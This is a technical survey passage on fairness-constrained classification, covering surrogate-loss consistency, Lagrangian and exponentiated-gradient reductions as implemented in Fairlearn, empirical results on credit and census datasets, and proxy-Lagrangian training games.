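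Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, showed that group-specific thresholds on η are also best when the constraint is on FPR gaps or equalized odds, if the model can use group membership as an input. A developer with good estimates of η could train without a fairness constraint and set these thresholds afterward.

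Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the first reductions in the gap lose little accuracy and later ones lose more. This makes the smallest achievable loss of accuracy a convex function of the fairness required, as Menon and Williamson proved. Zeng and colleagues proved the same for a broader class of gaps.

### Matching the two losses

Training replaces the gap as well as the errors. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues write the replacement as a second loss, which depends on the person's group instead of their label. Call it M_A(t) for positives in group A and M_B(t) for positives in group B. The program minimizes

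average of L over everyone − λ × average of M over the positives.

The minus sign comes from how Menon and Williamson measure fairness. If an observer can guess a positive person's group from the classifier's decision, the TPRs differ, so the objective favors scores that make the group harder to guess. The simplest choice is M_A(t) = −(1 − q)t and M_B(t) = qt. With q = s, this choice penalizes the difference between the groups' average scores, so it is the linear surrogate again.

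Song and colleagues proved that Fisher consistency depends on the two losses together. In all their worked examples, the fairness loss meets the ordinary condition with q in place of c. For equal opportunity, the theorem then requires that the accuracy loss meet the ordinary condition too, that M_A′(0) < M_B′(0), and that

L₋′(0) − L₊′(0) = M_B′(0) − M_A′(0).

The last requirement has no counterpart in ordinary classification. It follows from the slope of the combined objective at a score of zero, which for one person is

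−[L₋′(0) − L₊′(0)](η − c) + [M_B′(0) − M_A′(0)](λ/π)η(h − q).

If the two brackets are equal, this slope changes sign exactly where the best classifier switches from rejecting to accepting. The logistic loss and the linear fairness loss meet this condition, since both brackets equal 1. The theorem also assumes that the combined objective is strictly convex in each person's score and has a lower bound. The hinge loss is not strictly convex, so Song and colleagues verified its consistency separately.

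A mismatch between the brackets changes the effective weight on fairness. The hinge losses max(0, 1 − t) and max(0, 1 + t) have slopes of −1 and 1 at zero, a difference of 2. Paired with the linear fairness loss, they give the best classifier for half the intended weight. In the example with q = 0.5, a weight of 0.07 would act like 0.035, and the thresholds would be 0.526 and 0.476. A developer who tries several weights and checks the counted gap would correct for this without noticing it. Changing the weight λ cannot in general repair an accuracy loss with the wrong balance between positives and negatives, because that imbalance shifts the thresholds in both groups in the same direction.

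The theorem covers demographic parity and equal opportunity. Swapping the two labels extends it to a gap in false positive rates, but equalized odds needs a separate weight for each gap.

### How close is close enough

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum. A calibration inequality limits how far the decisions can be from the best ones when the surrogate objective is close to its minimum. Song and colleagues derived one for equal opportunity using half the hinge loss and the linear fairness loss, with c = q = 0.5 and a model that does not see group membership. If λ is below a limit that depends on the population, then for every model

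counted objective − its minimum ≤ surrogate objective − its minimum.

A model within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate objective is therefore within 0.01 of the lowest counted objective. For the logistic loss under demographic parity, the bound is the square root of half the surrogate objective's excess over its minimum, so an excess of 0.01 guarantees only that the model is within about 0.07 of the lowest counted objective.

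Even the stronger inequality bounds the gap only loosely when the weight λ is small. With equal numbers of positives in the two groups and λ = 0.07, the objective multiplies the gap by 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.0175. An excess of 0.01 in the objective would allow a TPR gap 0.57 larger than the best classifier's, if the error term stayed the same.

### Fairness weights that are too large

The limit on λ keeps the problem well posed. The linear fairness loss has a constant slope however extreme a score becomes, and the steepness of the hinge loss never exceeds a fixed level. If the fairness term is steeper than that level, the objective keeps falling as the score goes to infinity, so it has no minimum.

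With c = q = 0.5 and a model that sees group membership, the weight must stay below π for group A and below π(1 − η)/η for every person in group B. The people most likely to be positive therefore determine group B's limit. If 35 percent of people are positives and someone in group B has a 90 percent chance of repaying, the limit is 0.35 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.039, which is less than the weight of 0.07 in the example. As the highest probability in group B approaches 1, the limit approaches zero.

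A model that could set every score separately would still classify these people as the best classifier does, because their scores diverge in that direction. But a real model uses the same parameters for everyone, so making a few scores extreme can move other people's scores across the threshold. Replacing the hinge loss with the exponential loss removes the limit on the loss's slope, which then grows without bound as these scores become more extreme.

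Song and colleagues simulated the problem for demographic parity, using the logistic loss, the linear fairness loss and samples of 20,000 people. They confined the two features to a bounded region because the limit would otherwise have been zero. Within that region, the limit was 1.1808. The excess in the counted objective was lowest at the intended weight of 0.6 and rose steeply beyond the limit. It also rose when they changed the cost or balance parameter.

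These results are a weak test of the derivative conditions. The pair of losses meets the conditions at every weight, so the increase on either side of 0.6 probably occurs only because Song and colleagues trained the model for one trade-off and scored it on another. They also gave the model the true probabilities of the label and the group as inputs, which no developer has.

### A test on credit defaults

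The second test used 150,000 consumer credit records, of which 6.7 percent ended in serious delinquency within two years. A positive is a borrower who defaults, and "accepting" someone means flagging them as a risk. The groups were borrowers under 25 and everyone else, and age was not an input to the model. A false negative counted four times as much as a false positive.

| Hinge loss, fairness weight | TPR gap | Average cost of errors |
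|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1273 | 0.0401 |
| 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0399 |
| 2 | 0.489 | higher |

As the weight increased, the gap nearly vanished with no increase in cost, then grew to almost four times its original size. Cost and gap began rising together at a weight of about 1.1, which Song and colleagues attribute to the penalty overpowering the hinge loss. They do not report the limit for these data, and it may be below 0.9. The limit can reach 0.9 only if no borrower with an even chance of defaulting would have more than a 3.6 percent chance of being under 25 if they did default. The average among defaulters is 2.2 percent, and features such as having few credit accounts may well raise a borrower's chance above 3.6 percent.

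With the logistic loss, the gap fell to 0.0051 at a weight of 0.4. The slope condition may explain the low weight. If Song and colleagues weighted the logistic loss by 0.8 and 0.2 and kept the same linear fairness loss, the slopes would differ by a factor of two. A weight of 0.4 would then act like 0.8, which is close to the best weight for the hinge loss.

The precision of these figures is misleading because the data contain only about 217 defaulters under 25. Detecting one more of them changes that group's TPR by 0.0046, three times the reported gap of 0.0015. Equal TPRs here mean the lender detects the same share of defaulters in both age groups. Young borrowers who would have repaid have more reason to care about the FPR, which Song and colleagues do not report by group.

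### Simpler models and hard limits

Fisher consistency assumes that the model can represent the best classifier. A linear model often cannot, so reducing its errors on some people can increase its errors on others. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) studies this situation for a single accuracy loss. If the developer restricts only which sets of people the classifier may accept, minimizing a hinge loss still finds the best permitted classifier, and no other kind of surrogate loss guarantees this. If the developer also restricts the form of the score, as a linear model does, even minimizing a hinge loss can fail to find the best permitted classifier.

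The hinge loss remains consistent under some restrictions on the classifier. For example, a lender might require that an applicant who is at least as good on every feature never receive a worse decision. Kitagawa and colleagues proved that the hinge loss is consistent under this requirement if the program searches over all scoring functions between −1 and 1 that never decrease as a feature improves. They did not analyze a fairness loss subtracted from the accuracy loss, so the guarantee does not cover Song's pairs.

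The theory also ignores the error from estimating everything on a finite sample. It fixes the trade-off in advance, whereas a developer usually wants to limit the gap, but for counted objectives this makes little difference. Menon and Williamson showed that, with finitely many combinations of features, some weight gives the same lowest cost as a hard limit, although the classifier may have to decide some cases at random. Suppose several applicants have identical features, and accepting them all gives a gap of 0.08 while rejecting them all gives 0.02. To meet a limit of 0.05 exactly, the classifier accepts each with probability one half. Zeng and colleagues derived the thresholds and the randomization for any permitted gap.

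The difference is large for surrogates, and it explains how the linear surrogate can be Fisher consistent and still fail as badly as it did on CelebA. Suppose the eight scores used earlier, with a linear gap of zero and a TPR gap of −0.5, came from training without a constraint. These scores already satisfy any limit on the linear gap, so the fairness weight stays at zero, and training produces the best classifier for a developer who places no value on equality. The surrogate leads to the right decisions for each given weight, but limiting the surrogate gap selects the wrong weight.

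*SLIDE* (2022) identifies the same problem with the hinge function. A constraint built from the hinge is not guaranteed to become equivalent to the counted constraint, even as the data grow without limit. *SLIDE* proposes a different surrogate for the step, designed so that the two constraints do become equivalent. For a single constraint, SearchFair instead keeps a simple surrogate and chooses its weight by the counted gap.

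## Lagrange multipliers and the reduction to weighted classification

SearchFair tunes a single weight, but equalized odds with two groups involves four limits, and each may need a weight of its own. The Lagrangian is the standard tool for setting several weights at once. It adds each constraint's violation to the error, multiplied by a non-negative number called the multiplier. For the limit that group A's TPR exceed group B's by at most c, it is

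L(h, λ) = error of h + λ × [TPR of A − TPR of B − c],

where h is a classifier and λ the multiplier. The error and the TPRs are counted from decisions, so no surrogate has entered yet.

The Lagrangian defines a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the classifier and pays L to the other, who chooses the multiplier λ. If the classifier violates the limit, the second player can make the payment arbitrarily large by raising λ. If it satisfies the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the second player's best choice is λ = 0 and the payment is just the error. If the first player must choose before seeing λ, they should therefore pick the most accurate classifier that satisfies the limit, which is what the developer wants.

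Training programs use the other order, fixing λ and then searching for the best classifier, because that problem is easier. The two orders can give different results.

### The duality gap

The invented numbers used earlier for levelling down illustrate the difference. Group B's next positives came with 1, 2, 3 and 5 additional negatives, and a stricter threshold in group A first dropped five positives and four negatives. Suppose the nine people dropped from group A have identical records, so a classifier must accept all or none of them. With a slack of 0.1, three classifiers matter.

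| Classifier | TPR in A | TPR in B | TPR gap | Mistakes | 200 × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 36 | 36 + 10λ |
| M2 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 37 | 37 |
| M3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 37 | 37 − 10λ |

M1 violates the limit, so the most accurate permitted classifier makes 37 mistakes. But if the second player has to choose λ first, the first player can always bring the Lagrangian below 37. At λ = 0.05, the Lagrangian is 36.5 for both M1 and M3, and at any other λ it is below 36.5 for one of them. The duality gap is therefore half a mistake. Because of this gap, no multiplier leads to M2, although M2 makes as few mistakes as M3 and treats both groups' positives at least as well.

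Mixing classifiers closes the duality gap. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant and uses M1 on heads and M3 on tails, the expected number of mistakes is 36.5 and the expected TPR gap is 0.1. The mixture satisfies the limit on average and makes fewer mistakes than any single classifier that satisfies it. This works in general because the error and the rates of a mixture are weighted averages of those of its members. The Lagrangian is therefore linear in the mixing probabilities as well as in the multipliers, and such games have the same value whichever player moves first.

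The problem is worse for neural networks. Cotter and colleagues point out that when the loss or the constraints are not convex, there may be no pair of model and multipliers at which training settles, so it can oscillate between solutions forever. Allowing distributions over models restores an equilibrium, but two applicants with identical records can then get different decisions, a drawback the next section discusses.

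### From multipliers to example weights

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds a training method on this game. It shows that finding the best classifier for fixed multipliers is an ordinary classification problem in which some people count more than others.

Each example's weight is the amount by which classifying it correctly lowers the Lagrangian, multiplied by 200. Accepting one of group A's 50 positives lowers the error by 1/200 but raises the group's TPR by 1/50, which adds λ/50 to the penalty, so its weight is 1 − 4λ. Accepting one of group B's 20 positives lowers the error by 1/200 and the penalty by λ/20, so its weight is 1 + 10λ. The constraint does not involve negatives, so their weight stays at 1.

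| λ | Weight of A's positives | Weight of B's positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, relabelled as negatives | 4 |

When λ is above 0.25, accepting a positive in group A does more harm than good, which means its weight is negative. Learners cannot use negative weights, so the program relabels these people as negatives with weight 4λ − 1. It uses the new labels only for that round of training and still calculates the error and TPRs from the true labels.

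At λ = 0.05, the next positive in group B has weight 1.5 and comes with one negative, so the best classifier accepts both. The positive after that comes with two negatives, whose combined weight is more than 1.5. In group A, the five positives on the margin have a total weight of 5 × 0.8 = 4, equal to that of the four negatives that come with them, so M1 and M3 tie.

If everyone's group and probability of being positive were known, the same weights would give a threshold of 1/1.8 = 0.556 in group A and 1/2.5 = 0.4 in group B. These are the group-specific thresholds that Menon and Williamson derived for a fixed trade-off. The reduction also works when the classifier does not take group membership as an input, because the fairness constraints affect training only through the weights. The developer then needs group membership only for the training data.

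Limits on the FPR change the weights of negatives in the same way. With a multiplier μ on the FPR gap (A − B), a negative has weight 1 + 4μ in group A and 1 − 2.5μ in group B, because A has 50 negatives and B has 80.

### Updating the multipliers

The method repeats two steps. A standard learner trains a classifier on the weighted data, and then an update rule called exponentiated gradient adjusts the multipliers. The rule keeps a running total θₖ for each constraint k, starting at zero, and sets

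λₖ = Λ × exp(θₖ) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)],

where the cap Λ limits the sum of all the multipliers. (Agarwal and colleagues write B for this cap.) After each round, the program adds η times the constraint's violation to θₖ, where η is a step size. A violated constraint gains weight, and a constraint with room to spare loses it.

Suppose the running example has one constraint, a slack of 0.1, Λ = 0.1 and η = 2, and the learner breaks the tie in the first round by returning M1.

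| Round | θ | λ | Weights of positives (A, B) | Classifier | Violation | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.80, 1.50 | M1 | 0.05 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0525 | 0.79, 1.52 | M3 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.80, 1.50 | M1 | 0.05 | +0.1 |

The small rise in λ is enough to change the decision for the nine people in group A from accept to reject, and λ then falls again. The classifiers alternate indefinitely, so no single one is the solution. The program returns a mixture that picks one of the trained classifiers at random, each with probability equal to its share of the rounds. After two rounds, the mixture uses M1 and M3 with probability 1/2 each.

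To decide when to stop, the program checks how much either player could gain by deviating from the averages so far. After two rounds the average multiplier is 0.05125. M3 is the best reply to it, with an objective value of 36.4875, compared with 36.5 for the mixture. The first player could therefore gain only 0.0125 of a mistake, and the second player could gain nothing because the mixture exactly meets the limit.

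A developer normally limits the gap in both directions. The multipliers for these two limits then start out equal and cancel in the weights, so the first round trains an ordinary classifier.

### The guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, neither player can gain more than

ν = 2ρΛ √(log(K + 1)/t)

after t rounds, where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest violation that any available classifier could have. On the training data, the mixture's error is then within 2ν of the lowest error that any mixture can reach while meeting the limits, provided some mixture meets them. No limit is exceeded by more than (1 + 2ν)/Λ.

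The limit on the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, but it grows with the square of the cap. With Λ = 0.1, as in the example, the bound on the violation is above 10, which is too large to be informative. Lowering it to about 0.01 requires a cap of 100. For equalized odds with two groups and ν = 0.01, the theorem then requires up to 16 × 100² × log(9)/0.01², or about 3.5 billion rounds. Each round trains a classifier, so nobody runs the method for that long. This is a worst-case limit, and the stopping check usually ends training far sooner.

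For new people drawn from the same population, the bounds on the error and on each constraint violation each include an additional statistical term. With most families of models, the term for the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of people. The term for each constraint shrinks only with the square root of the number of people in the subsets it compares. In the running example, group B's TPR is estimated from 20 positives, and one part of the bound is 2/√20 = 0.45, more than twice the original TPR gap. Reducing that part to 0.01 would take 40,000 positives in group B, and adding people to group A would not help.

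### Grid search

With few constraints, a developer can try a range of multipliers instead of solving the game, train one classifier for each, and keep the one with the best balance of error and gap. Agarwal and colleagues propose this for developers who want a single classifier without randomness. For equal opportunity with two groups, the search varies only one number, because only the difference between the multipliers for the two directions matters. The classifiers trained this way are the best classifiers in the running example.

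| λ | TPR in A | TPR in B | TPR gap | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 36 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 37 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 38 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 41 |

With a slack of 0.1, the search would return M3 (second row). It cannot find M2 no matter how fine the grid is, even though M2 would have avoided levelling down in group A.

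The grid grows quickly with the number of groups. Equalized odds needs two dimensions for two groups and six for four groups. At 20 values per dimension, that means training 400 classifiers for two groups and 64 million for four.

### The original experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets: Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (7,918), a dataset on whether law students passed the bar exam (20,649), and the Dutch census (60,420). They trained on three quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest, with slacks from 0.001 to 0.1. In one version of Adult, they combined sex and race into four groups. They measured the violation as the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate.

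For equalized odds, the experiments compared the reduction with an unconstrained classifier and with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. For demographic parity, they added two older methods by Kamiran and Calders. One reweights the training examples once, and the other relabels those close to the decision boundary.

The results are curves of error against constraint violation. On every dataset except the Dutch census, the reduction removed most of the disparity with little increase in error. The Dutch census had the largest relative increase. At a given violation, no other method had lower error than the reduction, within statistical uncertainty. One-time reweighting often left a substantial disparity, and relabelling often gave classifiers with both more error and more disparity than another method's. Post-processing brought the disparity close to zero but sometimes made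 more errors than the reduction did at a similar disparity. Grid search sometimes missed the smallest disparities on the training data but did about as well as the full method on the test data, so there is less practical reason to randomize when there are only two groups.

### When the learner minimizes a surrogate

The guarantee assumes that in every round the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted number of mistakes. Real learners minimize a surrogate loss instead. Logistic regression minimizes the weighted logistic loss, and boosted trees minimize a similar loss step by step. Cotter and colleagues note that assuming a perfect learner sidesteps the difficulty that counts have no useful gradient. In practice, the reduction removes the surrogate from the constraint but still uses one in the learner.

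A surrogate loss does less damage in the learner's training step than in the fairness constraint, because the multipliers are updated using rates computed from the classifier's actual decisions. If the new weights change the classifier too little to close the gap in true positive rates, the multipliers keep rising until the decisions change or their sum reaches the cap. A method that constrains a surrogate for the gap lacks this correction, so it can stop while the actual gap is still large.

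*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to more than two classes and quantifies the effect of an imperfect learner. If the learner's classifier is always within τ of the lowest possible Lagrangian, the bound on what the players can gain rises from ν to ν + τ. This adds up to 2τ to the error in the guarantee but only 2τ/Λ to the violation, so an imperfect learner should mainly reduce accuracy. However, the weights grow with the multipliers. If a learner misses the optimum by a fixed share of the total weight, τ grows with the cap Λ, and dividing by Λ then does little to reduce the added violation.

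τ is usually impossible to compute, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is intractable in general. The stopping check does not reveal τ either, because it uses the same learner to estimate how much the first player could gain. If the learner misses a better classifier, the check underestimates this gain, and the program may stop too early.

### Fairlearn and recent tests

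The code for the paper grew into Fairlearn, the open-source toolkit whose quick-start example Mittelstadt and colleagues used to demonstrate levelling down. The developer supplies any learner that accepts example weights and chooses a constraint. Fairlearn then trains for at most 50 rounds by default. In each round, it computes the weights and temporary labels, calls the learner's usual training function and updates the multipliers. It also solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of the classifiers trained so far. To classify a person, it draws one classifier from the mixture.

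Two settings are easy to misread. The first is the slack, which again limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the stated bound. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, warns of this in the grid-search version in IBM's AI Fairness 360. The second is the tolerance δ in the algorithm of Boubekraoui and colleagues, which extends Fairlearn's code. It looks like a slack, but each constraint has its own separate limit, and δ sets the cap Λ = 1/δ.

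This distinction may explain a result in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026), which applied exponentiated gradient to XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on 12 tasks from six datasets. Varying what the paper calls the fairness-violation tolerance from 0.01 to 0.90 made almost no difference. Under equalized odds, the average gap on test data stayed between 0.083 and 0.090, compared with 0.099 without a constraint. Under demographic parity, the acceptance gap was 0.066 at a tolerance of 0.90, compared with 0.100 without a constraint. A slack of 0.90 would permit practically every classifier, so the gaps at that tolerance should have matched those without a constraint. Kenfack and colleagues probably varied the cap and left the slack unchanged. Even at a tolerance of 0.90, the cap would be about 1.1, and in the running example a multiplier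 of that size would give group B's positives a weight of 12.

One likely reason equalized odds improved so little is that boosted trees can fit their training data very closely. If a model classifies nearly every training example correctly, both groups have a TPR near 1 and an FPR near 0, so the constraint is already nearly satisfied on the training data. Demographic parity still requires changes when base rates differ, which is consistent with its larger effect in these tests.

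Kenfack and colleagues also report that the AUC, the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, fell from 0.803 to about 0.70. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.780 to about 0.778. The AUC probably fell because a mixture of a few yes-or-no classifiers can produce only a few distinct scores and so ranks people coarsely. The lower AUC matters to a lender only if it needs a ranking rather than just decisions.

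The constraint had a larger effect with other learners. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) ran Fairlearn's reduction with equalized odds on four datasets, using five-fold cross-validation. They measured the gap as the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. The F1 score combines precision and the TPR.

| Dataset | Gap, unconstrained | Gap, reduction | F1, unconstrained | F1, reduction |
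|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| Adult | 0.142 | 0.061 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.538 | 0.449 |
| COMPAS | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

The gap more than halved on German credit and Adult. On Bank Marketing, the gap shrank less and F1 fell much more. The COMPAS row is hard to interpret because an F1 of 0.967 is far better than anyone achieves when predicting rearrest from criminal records. The features probably included information that reveals the label. The German credit result is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.132 across folds.

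The reduction can produce a useless classifier when the base learner is weak. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, tested Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient with a slack of 0.05 on the TPR gap, in experiments built on decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The gap was 0.000 on both Adult and German credit, with accuracies of 0.761 and 0.700, and these results did not vary across ten random splits of the data. Each accuracy equals the share of the more common label in the dataset, so the classifiers almost certainly gave everyone the same decision. This would be expected if each classifier in the mixture was a single stump, because on Adult the negatives can be the majority on both sides of a stump's split. Boosting avoids the problem by adding many stumps into one score. Asiaee and Aryan's own method, which boosts with adjusted weights,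 had a gap of 0.043 and an accuracy of 0.811 on Adult. On COMPAS, the reduction did not collapse. Its TPR gap was 0.050, compared with 0.188 for ordinary boosting, but its accuracy was 0.586, compared with 0.669.

Demographic parity constrains acceptance rates, which does not reliably reduce gaps in error rates, so a developer who cares about error rates should constrain them directly. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), exponentiated gradient with demographic parity ranked first on fairness in all 16 offline scenarios with simulated bias, and it also reduced a measure of unequal error rates that it had not constrained. Results on real data have been less favorable. Boubekraoui and colleagues used the original method with logistic regression on Adult and found that constraining acceptance rates made the gaps in error rates worse. When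 *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) applied Fairlearn's demographic parity constraint to XGBoost, disparities shrank overall, but more groups failed the check on TPRs.

Boubekraoui and colleagues also imposed demographic parity and equalized odds together. On three datasets, this reduced every gap they measured, though usually by less than the constraint designed for that gap did. The two criteria conflict when base rates differ, but a tolerance above zero leaves room for a compromise. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty if the criteria contradict each other outright.

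### Ratio criteria and many subgroups

Equal precision is not a rate constraint, so Agarwal and colleagues' method cannot enforce it. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2019) handle constraints like this by replacing one difficult constraint with a series of easier ones. Suppose the lower of two groups' precisions must be at least 0.8 times the higher. This holds exactly when both precisions lie between some number m and m/0.8. For a fixed m, both limits can be written as linear constraints, so a Lagrangian method can solve the problem. The algorithm tries a range of values for m and keeps the most accurate result. In the running example, the precisions are 0.8 and 0.6, a ratio of 0.75. With m = 0.64, group A could keep its precision of 0.8, and group B could comply by making six false positives instead of eight, for a precision of 12/18 = 0.67. The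 solution uses estimated probabilities of the label and the group, so its quality depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

Another extension increases the number of groups. A classifier that accepts only Black men and white women can have equal rates for both sexes and for both races while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, aim to protect all subgroups that a simple rule can define. If a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, too many to give each a multiplier. In their version of the game, the second player instead searches in every round for the subgroup with the largest violation. This search is itself a classification problem that is intractable in the worst case, so in practice they use an ordinary learner for it too. They also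 multiply each violation by the subgroup's share of the data, since rates in tiny subgroups are mostly noise. For FPRs, a limit of 0.01 on this product allows a difference of 0.2 from the overall rate if the subgroup's negatives make up 5 percent of all people, and any difference if they make up less than 1 percent.

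## Games in which only the model update uses the surrogate

The reduction to weighted classification trains a complete classifier in every round, which takes too long for a large neural network. Such a network learns through many small gradient steps, but counted rates provide no useful gradient. A developer can replace them with surrogates in the Lagrangian, but then the surrogate gap also determines how the multipliers change. They stop rising once that gap is within its limit, even if the counted gap still exceeds it.

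*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes a game in which the player who chooses the model uses a surrogate for each constraint, while the player who chooses the multipliers uses the counted rates. Updating the model requires knowing how each constraint changes with the parameters, which the surrogate provides. Updating the multipliers requires only the constraint's current value, because the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, and a program can always compute that value by counting. A surrogate that only the model player uses is called a proxy constraint.

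### Two players with different payoffs

Write gᵢ for the counted violation of constraint i, which is positive when the model breaks the limit, and g̃ᵢ for its surrogate, which must be at least as large as gᵢ for every model. The training loss also gets a weight, λ₀. All the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The model player chooses the parameters θ to minimize

λ₀ loss(θ) + λ₁ g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘ g̃ₘ(θ),

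and the multiplier player chooses the weights to maximize

λ₁ g₁(θ) + … + λₘ gₘ(θ).

The ratio λᵢ/λ₀ acts as an ordinary multiplier. If the model strictly satisfies every constraint, the multiplier player does best by putting all the weight on the loss, for a payoff of 0. If the model violates a constraint, the player does better by moving the weight to that constraint. Cotter and colleagues call the two players' payoff functions together the proxy-Lagrangian.

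In the running example, if the only constraint is that group A's TPR exceed group B's by at most 0.05, the counted violation is 0.15. Suppose the surrogate uses the hinge max(0, 1 + t) for acceptances in group A and max(0, 1 − t) for rejections in group B, where t is the score. If every accepted positive scores 1 and every rejected positive scores −1, the surrogate violation is 1.6 + 0.8 − 1.05 = 1.35. With a weight of ½, the constraint adds 0.675 to the objective the model player minimizes but only 0.075 to the one the multiplier player maximizes.

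In a zero-sum game those two amounts would be equal, but here one can change without the other. For example, raising the score of one rejected positive in group B from −1 to −0.2 lowers the surrogate violation by 0.04 but leaves the counted violation at 0.15.

### The algorithm

The program keeps a square table M with one row and one column for the loss and for each of the m constraints.

1. Set the model's parameters to zero and every entry of M to 1/(m + 1), so that each column adds up to 1.
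2. At the start of each round, find the weights λ that M leaves unchanged, which means Mλ = λ.
3. On a random batch of data, compute the gradient of the model player's payoff, using the surrogates.
4. Count how far the current model violates each constraint on a batch, using its actual decisions.
5. Move the parameters a small step against the gradient. If they leave the permitted region, return them to its nearest point.
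6. Multiply the entry of M in row j and column i by exp(η gⱼ λᵢ), where η is a step size and g₀ = 0 for the loss.
7. Divide each column of M by its sum, and start the next round.
8. After T rounds, return all T models and their weights.

With the single constraint above and η = 2, the weights start at ½ each. The violation of 0.15 multiplies the constraint's row by exp(2 × 0.15 × 0.5) = 1.16. After rescaling, the loss has a weight of 0.46 and the constraint has a weight of 0.54. The surrogate affects only steps 3 and 5, so the constraint's weight keeps rising until the counted rates satisfy the constraint.

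### Why the multiplier player must minimize swap regret

An ordinary multiplier update would add each violation to its multiplier. The update with the table M is more complicated because the theory requires a stronger property, low swap regret.

A player's regret is how much more the player could have earned in hindsight. External regret compares the player's earnings with those from making the best single choice in every round. Swap regret compares them with the earnings from the best rule for replacing each choice with another, such as moving all the weight on the loss to the first constraint. Each column of M tracks the best replacement for one possible choice.

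The difference matters because the method's final classifier is a mixture that draws the model from round t with probability proportional to λ₀ in that round. A high λ₀ usually means that the constraints looked satisfied, so those models get the most weight. But a multiplier player can have no external regret and still fail to respond to violations in those rounds. As an invented example, suppose the developer limits the TPR gap to 0.05 in both directions and training alternates between two models.

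| Rounds | TPR gap (A − B) | Violation, A − B ≤ 0.05 | Violation, B − A ≤ 0.05 | All weight on | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.20 | the loss | 0 |
| Even | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.10 | the second constraint | 0.10 |

The multiplier player earns 0.05 per round on average. Always choosing the loss would have earned 0, and always choosing either constraint would have earned −0.05, so the player has no external regret. But the final mixture contains only the odd-round models, which violate the first limit by 0.10. Moving the weight from the loss to the first constraint in the odd rounds would have doubled the average payoff to 0.10, so the swap regret is 0.05.

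In a zero-sum game, low external regret for both players is enough, because the model player is trying to reduce the same quantity that the multiplier player is trying to increase. Here the model player is reducing a different quantity, so the game is not zero-sum. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but finding one in such a game is PPAD-complete, which means that no efficient algorithm is known. The program can efficiently find a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the model player has low external regret and the multiplier player has low swap regret.

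### What the theorem guarantees

Let ε_θ be the model player's average external regret, ε_λ the multiplier player's average swap regret, and λ̄₀ the average weight on the loss. Cotter and colleagues proved that the mixture satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest loss of any model with g̃ᵢ ≤ 0 for every i + (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄₀

expected gᵢ ≤ ε_λ/λ̄₀ for every constraint i.

In the alternating example, ε_λ/λ̄₀ is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, which is exactly the violation.

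The second line concerns the counted constraints, as the developer wanted. The first compares the mixture only with models that satisfy the surrogate constraints, which can be much stricter than the counted ones. Suppose the minimum TPR is 0.7. A model that gives every positive a score of 0.5 has a TPR of 1, but its average hinge for rejections is 0.5, above the permitted 0.3, so the comparison excludes it. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee on the loss is no better than if both players had used the surrogate. They expect better results in practice because training can choose from the larger set of models that satisfy the counted constraints.

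Sometimes no model satisfies the hinge limits, so the comparison includes no models and the bound on the loss is vacuous. The hinge losses for accepting and rejecting the same person always add up to at least 2, so hinge limits of 0.05 on the TPR gap in both directions rule out every model, as with the paired bounds of Zhang and colleagues.

The bound on the violations also suffers. It is useful only if λ̄₀ is not too small, and the theorem provides a minimum,

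λ̄₀ ≥ (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ)/(γ + B),

only when some model satisfies every surrogate constraint with a margin γ. (B is the range of the loss.) Even with a margin of 0.1, a range of 1 and negligible regrets, λ̄₀ could be as low as 0.09, and the violation could be 11 times ε_λ.

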